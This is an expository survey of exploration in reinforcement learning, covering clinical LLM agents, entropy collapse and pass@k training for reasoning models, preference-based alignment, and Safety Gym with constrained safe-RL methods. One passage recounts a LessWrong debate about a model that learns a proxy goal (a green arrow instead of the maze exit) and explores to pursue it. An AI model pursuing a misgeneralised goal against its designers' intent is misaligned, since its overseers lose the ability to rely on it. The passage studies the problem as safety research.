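The coupling problem also arises when a language model has to ask questions before it makes a decision. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tried a split inspired by DREAM on MedGemma, a medical language model with four billion parameters. Their main task is a simulated emergency work-up for chest or abdominal pain. The model can ask about 18 findings, one at a time, and must then choose one of five actions, from routine care to emergency treatment. Its score is

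$$U - 0.03\,n$$

where $U$ is the value of the chosen action for the patient's hidden condition and $n$ is the number of questions. The questions are within-episode exploration, so the final policy has to pay for them. The best possible policy asks 3.9 questions on average.

All versions of the training had the model attempt each case eight times and reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. Murphy and Saenz compared three kinds of reward:

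- Outcome-only training used the score above and gave no credit for individual questions, much as developers train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer.
- The denser reward added a bonus for each question that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition.
- The split had one phase in which the model could only ask questions, and another in which it could only choose an action based on the answers. The first phase earned reward for making the hidden condition recoverable and the second for $U$ alone. A marker in the input told the network which phase it was in.

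They then tested every version on 60 new cases using the original score. The last column below shows the average value of the final decision, which is the average score plus the average amount deducted for questions.

| Training | Average score | Score on high-risk cases | Questions per case | Value of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
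| Denser reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 | 0.38 |
| Split, after 40 steps | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 | 0.46 |
| Split, after 60 steps | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Outcome-only training raised the average score but taught the model to ask fewer questions, and its score on high-risk cases fell. The split looks best after 40 steps, but Murphy and Saenz chose that point by looking at the test cases, which makes the result too optimistic. By the end of training, the split's average score was slightly below the denser reward's, its score on high-risk cases was practically the same, and it asked more than twice as many questions.

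The last column suggests why. The split led to better decisions than the denser reward, but the penalty for asking questions cancelled the gain. As Murphy and Saenz describe them, neither of the split's two rewards includes this penalty, whereas DREAM's explore policy receives a small penalty for every step. After 40 steps the model kept questioning patients who were not seriously ill. The share of these cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came close to the best possible score fell from 48% to 4%.

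The evidence is thin because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk and the split had a single training run, compared with three each for outcome-only training and the denser reward. A further experiment used 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk, and started from a model that had seen too few emergencies in its earlier training. The split had the higher average score (0.292 against 0.236), but the denser reward did better on high-risk cases (0.092 against 0.040). Both averages were below the 0.337 the model scored before training with either method.

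The denser reward also needs careful tuning. In a separate task on blood-thinner doses, the best policy asks roughly three questions. The model asked 1.2 with a small bonus for informative questions, 2.7 with a medium one and 4.1 with a large one.

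## Reasoning models rewarded only for the final answer

Outcome-only training, which taught the clinical model to ask fewer questions, is also the usual way to train reasoning models. These are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. The training algorithm scores only the answer, so a model can try and abandon several approaches without losing any reward.

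### How the training works

The method needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
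2. A program checks each final answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the network so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If one of eight attempts is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right attempt then gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it makes a good idea less likely if a later arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

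A wrong attempt at a maths problem harms nobody, and the next attempt starts from the same question. So the first two assumptions behind a separate exploration phase hold as long as the model only writes text, though they can fail for agents whose actions during training affect real systems. Exploration still takes computing time. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) sampled 16 attempts per problem. Training a model with only two billion parameters for 1,000 steps took about four hours on 128 Google chips.

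### Why training can stop exploring too early

The developer cares only about the finished model, so the attempts made during training could all be bad, as long as the model learned from them. But the training algorithm raises the expected reward of the same policy that generates those attempts, so that policy has to both gather the data and score well on it. First-Explore instead trains a separate policy to explore.

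Suppose a model usually attempts a type of problem with a familiar method that works 40% of the time. In 1% of attempts it tries another method, which works 10% of the time now but would work 90% of the time with practice. Most attempts with the second method fail, and a failed attempt has a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group succeeds. Training therefore tends to make the better method rarer before the model has learned to use it. When the model uses this method in 1% of attempts, it appears in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. If its use falls to 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

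Researchers often track this narrowing by the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of choosing token $y$ next. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. In a choice between two tokens, and with natural logarithms as above, that would mean picking the less likely one about once in 76 times instead of once in 21.

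Scores usually rise while entropy falls. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is performance, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so performance cannot rise above $b-a$. If the formula applied to the search agent, its 250 steps would have used up about 65% of the improvement available at the start. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that low entropy limits the size of later updates. In the extreme case, a model writes the same attempt eight times, so all eight get the same score and every advantage is zero.

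However, entropy is an imperfect warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without entropy falling, and that the relation between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task. It attributes entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and proposes changing their weight in training.

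A more direct test gives the model several attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 94%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. Training can raise pass@1 by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, while pass@k stays flat or falls.

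Chen and colleagues measured both for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@k, as percentages. The last column is for a method explained below.

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary training | Pass@k training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 2.4 / 4.8 | 3.3 / 3.8 | 4.0 / 5.3 |
| Enigmata (puzzles in text) | 4.8 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
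| KORBench (reasoning) | 36.5 / 45.9 | 37.7 / 45.6 | 47.7 / 63.5 |
| AIME 2025 (maths contest) | 4.2 / 15.8 | 5.4 / 19.1 | 7.1 / 22.4 |

Ordinary training raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks. Pass@k fell slightly on two of them but rose on the other two, roughly doubling on Enigmata. Narrowing is therefore a risk of this kind of training, but it doesn't always outweigh what the model learns.

### Attempts to keep entropy up

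The simplest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the training objective. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that this improved test results, and that a bonus weight of 0.005 worked better than 0.001. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a weight of 0.005 could make the model collapse, and smaller weights did less well than pass@k training. The two groups used different models and training set-ups, so their conflicting results mostly show that the weight is hard to choose. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that a design that concentrates learning on high-entropy tokens often fails to prevent collapse.

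The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that favour answers the model has rarely given, as well as a proof that training need not change the exploring policy. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the learner can reach a right answer from any point where random continuations sometimes succeed. It can therefore estimate how often random continuations succeed after each possible token, and always choose a token after which some do. This separates exploration from performance completely, but it has the same weakness as random pressing on the combination lock, because if only one continuation in a million is right, the estimates will be zero almost everywhere.

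### Rewarding a group if any attempt succeeds

Pass@k training changes the objective by dividing the attempts into groups of $k$ and rewarding a whole group if any attempt in it is correct. A second correct attempt adds nothing to the group's reward, so training does less to reinforce approaches that already work.

The algorithm can use the attempts more efficiently by considering every possible group. If $c$ of $N$ attempts are right, the fraction of groups with at least one right attempt is

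$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

Eight attempts, one of them right, can form 70 different groups of four. Of these, 35 contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 0.5, compared with 0.125 for a single attempt. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Putting the observed success rate of 1/8 into the formula for independent tries, $1-(7/8)^4$, gives 0.41, and this method underestimates pass@4 on average.

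Chen and colleagues first formed separate groups, then drew overlapping groups at random from the same attempts, and finally derived the exact average over all groups. The second method, with 32 attempts per problem, did about as well on pass@k as the first did with 128. The third removed the remaining randomness from the grouping and made training more stable.

In the exact version, the advantages within a problem still add up to zero, so the ratio between the advantages of right and wrong attempts is unchanged. But each problem's influence on training now depends much more on its difficulty. The table gives the advantage of a right attempt in a set of eight.

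| Right attempts out of 8 | Ordinary training | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0 |

Once five of the eight attempts are right, every group of four contains a right one, and the problem no longer affects the model. Ordinary training would keep making the successful attempts more likely at the expense of everything else. Chen and colleagues calculated that, in their own setting, ordinary training changes the model most on problems it solves half the time, while pass@k training changes it most on those it solves a quarter of the time.

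Walder and Karkhanis derived a similar method independently. In one version, a wrong attempt earns part of the reward because some of its groups contain a right one. If one of eight attempts is right and each group has four attempts, the right one earns 0.5 and each wrong one earns 0.21. In the version used in their experiments, an attempt earns only the amount by which it raises its group's best score. This also works for partial scores, such as the share of tests that a program passes.

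Rewarding wrong answers doesn't help in itself. When Chen and colleagues flipped the rewards for a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong attempts, the model got worse on both measures, and the decline grew with the share flipped. With pass@k training, the model's wrong answers to maze problems became more varied and its entropy stayed high, whereas with ordinary training their variety didn't grow and entropy settled at a low level.

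### What a single answer loses or gains

A higher pass@k helps someone who can check several answers, for instance by running a program's tests, but a user who takes the first answer needs a high pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis measured both on held-out problems, using two models of eight and nine billion parameters. The table compares the scores, in per cent, after ordinary training and after training for pass@8.

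| Model and task | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, new | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, maths | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1, maths | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

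In maths and coding, the new method lowered pass@1 by two to four points, so a developer who needs single answers would get a slightly worse final policy. On an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, ordinary training got stuck, and Gemma 2 found a right answer at least once during training for only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% under the new method. An entropy bonus reached 25% with the best of the several weights Walder and Karkhanis tried.

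A developer can avoid the loss in pass@1 by changing the goal during training. In one experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained a model to maximize pass@8 for the first 1,500 steps and pass@1 after that. The final model did as well on pass@1 as a model trained the ordinary way, and better on pass@k for every larger $k$ they tested. This works like an exploration phase followed by practice, although the model earns rewards in both.

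Chen and colleagues did the same with the seven-billion-parameter model. After both stages, its pass@1 on Enigmata was 30.8%, compared with 12.9% after ordinary training alone and 17.9% after pass@k training alone. Most of the improvement came from particular kinds of puzzle. On cryptography puzzles, the model scored 96.9% after both stages and 1.2% after ordinary training alone, while on sequential puzzles the scores were 10.6% and 9.6%. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on the cryptography puzzles with ordinary training alone, and the two-stage method raised its overall score only from 45.2% to 46.8%. Together with the ARC-AGI-1 results, this suggests that pass@k training helps most where ordinary training gets stuck.

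### Scoring progress during the reasoning

Pass@k training concerns exploration across attempts. A reasoning model also explores within an attempt, when it tries an approach, checks it and starts again. This makes the user wait longer and uses more computing, but a reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize it as long as the attempt stays within the length limit.

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* whether the extra reasoning is worth the extra compute. They split the reasoning into blocks, starting a new one wherever the model changes course with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each block, they make the model answer immediately and measure how often it is right.

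They applied this to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On maths problems where the 32-billion-parameter model wrote 41 to 45 blocks, accuracy did not improve steadily and sometimes fell as the reasoning went on. Stopping earlier and taking the most common of several sampled answers was often more accurate for the same amount of computing.

Qu and colleagues express the waste as a cumulative regret. Let $J_j$ be the chance of a right answer if the model has to stop after block $j$, and $J^*_j$ the chance for the best possible model with the same number of blocks. The regret over $k$ blocks is the expected value of

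$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} (J^*_j - J_j)$$

One attempt might have chances of answering correctly of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 after its four blocks, and another 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. They are equally good under outcome-only reward. If the best possible model had a chance of 0.9 throughout, their regrets would be 1.2 and 2.1. The second attempt would be much worse for a user who had to stop it early.

This cumulative regret covers the blocks of one attempt, not the steps of training. It measures how well the final policy explores when someone uses it, so a developer can minimise it while ignoring all losses during training.

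Nobody knows $J^*_j$ in practice, so Qu and colleagues give a bonus for progress, the amount by which a block raises the chance of a right answer. The bonuses for a whole attempt add up to the final chance minus the initial one. Both attempts in the example total 0.7, but they earn it in different blocks. The second block of the first attempt earns 0.3, while the second and third blocks of the other attempt earn nothing.

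The reinforcement-learning version cuts off an attempt after a random number of blocks. The model then writes several continuations from that point, half of which answer immediately while the other half keep reasoning. The algorithm compares their rewards, so further reasoning gains an advantage only if it leads to right answers more often than stopping does.

Qu and colleagues compared this with outcome-only training on two models of 1.5 billion parameters. The first model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% after outcome-only training. The second model's rose from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0%. The researchers describe the improvement as two to three times as large. That ratio is correct, but the difference is only about one percentage point. Both models had already learned from reinforcement learning or from a model trained that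 way, which left less room for improvement.

The saving in computing is larger. To reach the same accuracy, the new method needed about a third fewer tokens than outcome-only training, and about a fifth as many as the original model on one contest. A plain penalty on length did worse, lowering the first model's average to 50.8%. It discourages useful reasoning as well as waste, while the progress bonus still rewards a long attempt that keeps getting closer to the answer.

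### When only the top-ranked response counts

For many tasks no program can check the answer, and developers rely on people's preferences between responses. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, studies a simple loop for this. The current model writes a few responses to a prompt, a person picks the best, and the algorithm fits a reward function to all the choices so far. It then makes responses with a high estimated reward more likely:

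$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p_{\text{orig}}(a)\,e^{\eta R(x,a)}}{\sum_b p_{\text{orig}}(b)\,e^{\eta R(x,b)}}$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}(a)$ is the original model's probability of response $a$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the estimated reward, and a larger $\eta$ allows a larger change from the original model. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The loop is greedy because it always uses the current reward estimate and gives no bonus for trying uncertain responses.

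Kang judges it by temperature-zero regret. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero it always takes the option it ranks highest. If the estimate ranks response $a_R$ first and the truly best one is $a^*$, the regret in one round is the average over prompts of

$$R^*(x,a^*) - R^*(x,a_R)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. The other responses sampled for comparison don't count, however bad they are. Kang adds this up over all rounds, so the measure is similar to the deployment evaluation for robots, which scores the current best policy throughout training.

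Kang proves that the total stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. Earlier results allowed a total that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but they used a measure that scores the whole random policy. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a known, well-behaved class and that the best response always beats every other by some minimum margin. It has three main steps:

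- A wrong top choice requires an error of at least a certain size in the estimated reward, because of the margin.
- The formula for the new probabilities keeps every response within a fixed factor of its original probability, so the loop goes on collecting evidence about all of them.
- The chance of an error that large therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and the sum of these chances is finite.

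The logarithmic growth in the earlier measure comes from small errors in the policy's probabilities, which persist after the ranking is right. For example, if one of two responses is truly better by 1 point and the estimated difference is 0.8, the ranking is correct, but the policy may choose the better response 69% of the time instead of the ideal 73%. Kang attributes the growth entirely to the policy's deliberate randomness, which is not quite right, because the ideal policy in that measure is random too. If the estimated reward were exactly correct, the policy would still choose at random, but its regret would be zero.

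The fixed limit can also be enormous. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, $\eta$ is 1 and people compare two responses at a time, the formula contains a factor of $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. Regret in Kang's simulation was far lower, and was near zero well before round 100. But the simulation had only six possible responses. One of the two responses in each comparison came from the original policy, which chose among all six with equal probability, so the method explored a lot even though Kang calls it greedy.

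The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence of narrowing in reasoning models. The second step of its proof depends on staying close to the original model, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from that model, citing evidence that the penalty often has little effect on reasoning or makes it worse. Even with the penalty, an original model that finds the right proof to a problem once in a million attempts would provide very little evidence about that proof.

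### Exploring with preference feedback

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* argues for deliberate exploration instead. People usually judge a finished system by its performance, not by its behaviour while it learned, so simple regret is the natural measure for this kind of training. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts from existing comparisons between attempts and then collects new ones:

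1. From the data so far, it calculates how plausible each possible reward function and each possible set of transition probabilities is.
2. It draws two plausible combinations at random and computes the best policy for each.
3. It runs both policies, asks a person which attempt was better, and updates its beliefs.
4. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most plausible combination.

The two policies differ most where the data are least conclusive, so the comparisons tend to be about questions the data haven't yet settled. The idea comes from top-two Thompson sampling.

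PSPL also accounts for the quality of the earlier comparisons, using one parameter for how well the rater knows the true reward and another for how consistently the rater acts on that knowledge. In tests on two standard simulated tasks, regret was lower when the rater was more competent or the initial dataset was larger. PSPL also had lower simple regret than two earlier preference-based methods. In an image generation test, its images earned higher final rewards than those of one of these methods.

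For a fixed initial dataset, the bound on simple regret shrinks like $\sqrt{S^2AH^3/K}$, where $K$ is the number of new comparisons and $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps. It also shrinks exponentially with the number of old comparisons, which seems too optimistic. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, there are 200,000 combinations of state, action and step, and 200 old comparisons cover at most 8,000 of them. The formula has no separate term for this coverage, although poor coverage increases regret, according to the accompanying discussion. The bound is also of little use for language models, where $S$ is enormous because every possible text counts as a state.

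## Safety Gym and the counting of harm during training

A factory robot that starts training by moving at random could hit a worker. In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for measuring how much harm an agent does while it learns. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they made it because they expected that simulators would not be good enough for tasks involving people or very complex systems. Developers would then have to train agents in the real world, where early failures can cause injuries.

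### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and moves on a flat surface, Car steers with two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of places, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of places. Depending on the environment, it must also avoid some of the following:

- forbidden areas on the floor
- fragile vases
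- fixed pillars
- moving objects, which the designers call gremlins
- buttons other than the one it has to press

Each combination of robot and task comes in a version with some hazards and a version with many, which makes 18 environments. Nine more have no hazards and let researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

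An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step in which the robot does something unsafe has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. A robot that spends 40 steps in a forbidden area and touches a vase for another 5 has a cost of 45 for that episode. The robot carries on with its task after an unsafe step, and the next episode starts afresh. Safety Gym therefore takes harm during learning into account, but it still assumes that the world can be reset.

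### A limit on harm instead of a fixed penalty

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to set. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Ray and colleagues add that if the fine is too high, the agent may learn nothing, and that nobody can work out the right fine before training.

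Their alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which has a cost function as well as a reward function. The designer chooses an acceptable amount of harm, and the algorithm has to find the best policy within that limit:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in one episode, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. In the experiments $d$ was 25, so the robot was allowed to act unsafely for an average of 25 steps per episode.

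Ray and colleagues prefer this to defining safety by ergodicity, as Moldovan and Abbeel did, because a rule against irreversible actions also excludes good ones, such as gluing two parts together. They also respond to the objection that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. In their view, an algorithm could learn the costs from human judgments, and a rule against hitting people would remain useful when the robot's task changed. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture and didn't test it.

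### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method looks for the best policy within the limit by adjusting the fine during training. It combines reward and cost into one quantity, where $\lambda$ is the fine for each unit of cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
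2. If the average cost per episode is above $d$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$. If it is below $d$, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$, but never below zero.
3. The algorithm changes the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

Suppose a shortcut through a forbidden area earns 2 extra points and takes 5 unsafe steps. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 points, so the shortcut is still worth taking, but it stops being worthwhile once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. If the robot averages 75 unsafe steps per episode, and the algorithm starts $\lambda$ at 0 and raises it after each batch by 0.001 for every step above the limit of 25, then $\lambda$ grows by 0.05 per batch and passes 0.4 after nine batches. With 30 episodes per batch, as for Point and Car in the benchmark, the robot has by then taken 20,250 unsafe steps.

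The method therefore reacts to harm after it happens. Ray and colleagues point out that the algorithms they tested must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They thought it more promising for an agent to learn from memories of unsafe events or from a model that predicts them.

### Counting the harm done in training

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's average reward and cost per episode, along with the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. These measures include all the harm an agent does during training, but not the reward it misses while it learns.

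Agents with the same final policy can differ greatly in how many unsafe steps they took during training. Suppose two agents each train for 10,000 episodes and learn the same final policy, which takes 25 unsafe steps per episode. The first agent takes 100 unsafe steps per episode for the first 1,000 episodes and 25 per episode after that. The second takes 100 per episode for the first 9,000 episodes before dropping to 25. Their simple regret is the same, but the first agent takes 325,000 unsafe steps in training and the second takes 925,000. Their cost rates are 0.0325 and 0.0925.

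The rate makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but it can also mislead. If the first agent trained for another 10,000 episodes and stayed exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, it would still take 250,000 more unsafe steps. Its total would rise to 575,000 while its cost rate fell to about 0.029. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can hide early harm in the average, and that an agent whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as one whose cost is steady.

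Safety Gym ranks any agent whose final policy exceeds the cost limit below every agent whose final policy respects it, however little harm the lower-ranked agent did in training. The cost rate, which measures harm during training, affects the ranking only among agents whose final policies are within the limit.

### What the benchmark found

The benchmark compared two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO is designed to keep the policy within the limit by calculating a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the limit.

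| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions did about a quarter as much harm in training as PPO and ended close to the limit, but they lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO's result surprised Ray and colleagues, because earlier work had found it better than Lagrangian methods at enforcing limits. They attribute its failure to approximation errors in tasks harder than those in the earlier tests.

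The averages also combine very different results for different robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept a reward of 0.57. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian scored 0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05, although PPO and TRPO both taught this robot to walk and do its tasks. The Lagrangian versions had low cost rates here too, but a robot that gets almost nothing done has few chances to do harm. The researchers ran each algorithm only three times per environment and tuned the settings by hand, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

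Later work, including the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), built on the environments. Three of the four 2026 algorithms described below were tested on Safety Gym tasks.

### A dispute about what safe exploration means

In 2019 and 2020, researchers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about what this kind of research was for. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was concerned about models that acquire a goal in training that differs from their designers' goal. He argued that such a model explores to get better at pursuing the goal it already has, and has no reason to look for evidence that this goal is wrong.

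Suppose designers want a model to reach the end of a maze, but a green arrow marks the end of every training maze, and the model learns to look for green arrows. In a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else, the model may explore skilfully to find the arrow, but it won't try both the arrow and the end of the maze to find out which one its designers wanted.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that Hubinger had confused within-episode exploration with across-episode exploration. Human-designed rules, such as random actions or an entropy bonus, drive across-episode exploration. The model doesn't decide what would be useful to learn, so its goal can't distort that choice. Shah accepted that a model with a goal could affect its exploration within an episode.

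The reply clearly holds for random actions chosen by a fixed rule. It is weaker for an entropy bonus, because the policy still determines how likely each action is, and training can't reinforce an action that the model almost never tries. But neither kind of exploration would correct the model if every training maze had its arrow at the end, since no attempt could reach the arrow or the end without reaching both, so the designers would have to vary the mazes. Shah also suggested that an agent uncertain about its goal would have a reason to test the alternatives. Hubinger agreed, but said it was unclear how to build such an agent or check that the attempt had succeeded.

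Hubinger accepted the distinction and restated his position in *Exploring safe exploration*. He rejected the idea that safe exploration means avoiding accidental mistakes, because it isn't clear from whose point of view a mistake is accidental. A model that fails at something it was trying to do lacks ability. If an accident is anything that scores badly, the term covers every failure in an unfamiliar situation. He proposed instead that safe exploration means improving across-episode exploration. Shah answered that the usual definition takes the engineer's point of view. He thought this made sense for a car that has to learn without a single collision, but agreed that it didn't for powerful AI systems. Safety Gym doesn't need to define an accident, because its cost function specifies which events count.

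Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym and posted as Aray, expected the distinction between the two kinds of exploration to become obsolete. People learn without dividing their lives into episodes, and he thought AI systems would eventually do the same. He also expected the line between accidents and ordinary costs to blur, since a robot arm should avoid both crashes and movements that wear it out. He held both views only weakly.

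If episodes disappear, training no longer ends at a set point where the final policy takes over, so the natural measure is the total harm over the agent's working life. But Shah thought there would still be a related distinction between exploration that training rewards and exploration that it doesn't. First-Explore supports this view, because training rewards its explore policy for a search that runs over several episodes, so the distinction doesn't depend on the boundary between episodes. Ray's prediction has not come true in most of the algorithms below, which still start each episode with a reset.

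Another commenter proposed doing without a special definition, because if catastrophes account for most of the total regret, any algorithm that keeps its regret low over all episodes has to be safe. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that somebody has given catastrophes the right weight, which is also the problem with a fixed fine. Typical regret guarantees are also too loose to provide much safety. If regret over $N$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt{N}$, and $C$ is as large as the loss from one catastrophe, the guarantee permits 100 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes. Where a mistake can be permanent, no algorithm can guarantee low regret without prior knowledge or help.

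### Less harm in training, without a guarantee

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on harm during training. They define the primary objective of safe exploration as keeping the total cost incurred during training low while still learning a policy with a high reward. They also aim to reduce the number of rare episodes with very high costs.

SHAPO modifies how existing algorithms update a policy. An ordinary update calculates which small change to the network would improve the policy most, and makes that change. SHAPO first moves the network slightly in the direction that makes the policy worse, calculates the best change from there, and then applies that change to the original network. The update therefore allows for the possibility that the policy is worse than it appears from the limited data.

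Mani and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the agent draws its actions from a bell curve. For an action three standard deviations from the average, their formula with a shift of 0.1 standard deviations makes the update about 30% larger than usual if the action was harmful and about 24% smaller if it turned out well. The agent therefore learns more from rare failures and is slower to adopt rare successes.

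The researchers added SHAPO to several constrained algorithms and tested them on two Safety Gym tasks and two simulated walking robots, with five runs each. SHAPO reduced harm in training, raised reward, or did both, with no sign that the extra caution lowered the final reward. The comparison favours SHAPO somewhat, because the researchers tuned its additional settings but left those of the original algorithms unchanged. The method gives no guarantee about the harm in any particular episode or in total.

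Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, try to keep costs within the limit while the agent collects data. Their algorithm, COX-Q, learns from stored experience, so it needs fewer new attempts. It uses a separate exploration policy to collect the data, and a limit on the cost of the policy being trained doesn't automatically apply to this one. COX-Q therefore adjusts every exploratory action:

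1. It starts from the action that the trained policy would take and finds a direction in which the reward might be higher.
2. If the estimated cost is already above the limit, it picks a direction that should not raise the cost or lower the reward.
3. It moves in that direction only as far as the estimated cost allows. In most of the experiments, it also made these moves smaller when recent costs were too high.

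This keeps the expected cost within the limit only if the estimates are accurate, and early in training they often aren't. On Safety Gym tasks the agent rarely meets a hazard, and COX-Q at first underestimated the costs and exceeded the limit, though the costs later fell below it. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of other constrained methods, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how much the limit reduced the reward.

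Driving experiments with COX-Q show that methods can reach similar final policies with very different amounts of harm during training. A simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. The table compares COX-Q with ORAC, which doesn't limit the cost of exploration, and CAL, which estimates costs cautiously. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road.

| Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 2,000 test drives |
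|---|---|---|
| COX-Q | 1,123 | 14 |
| ORAC | 3,589 | 19 |
| CAL | 739 | 24 |

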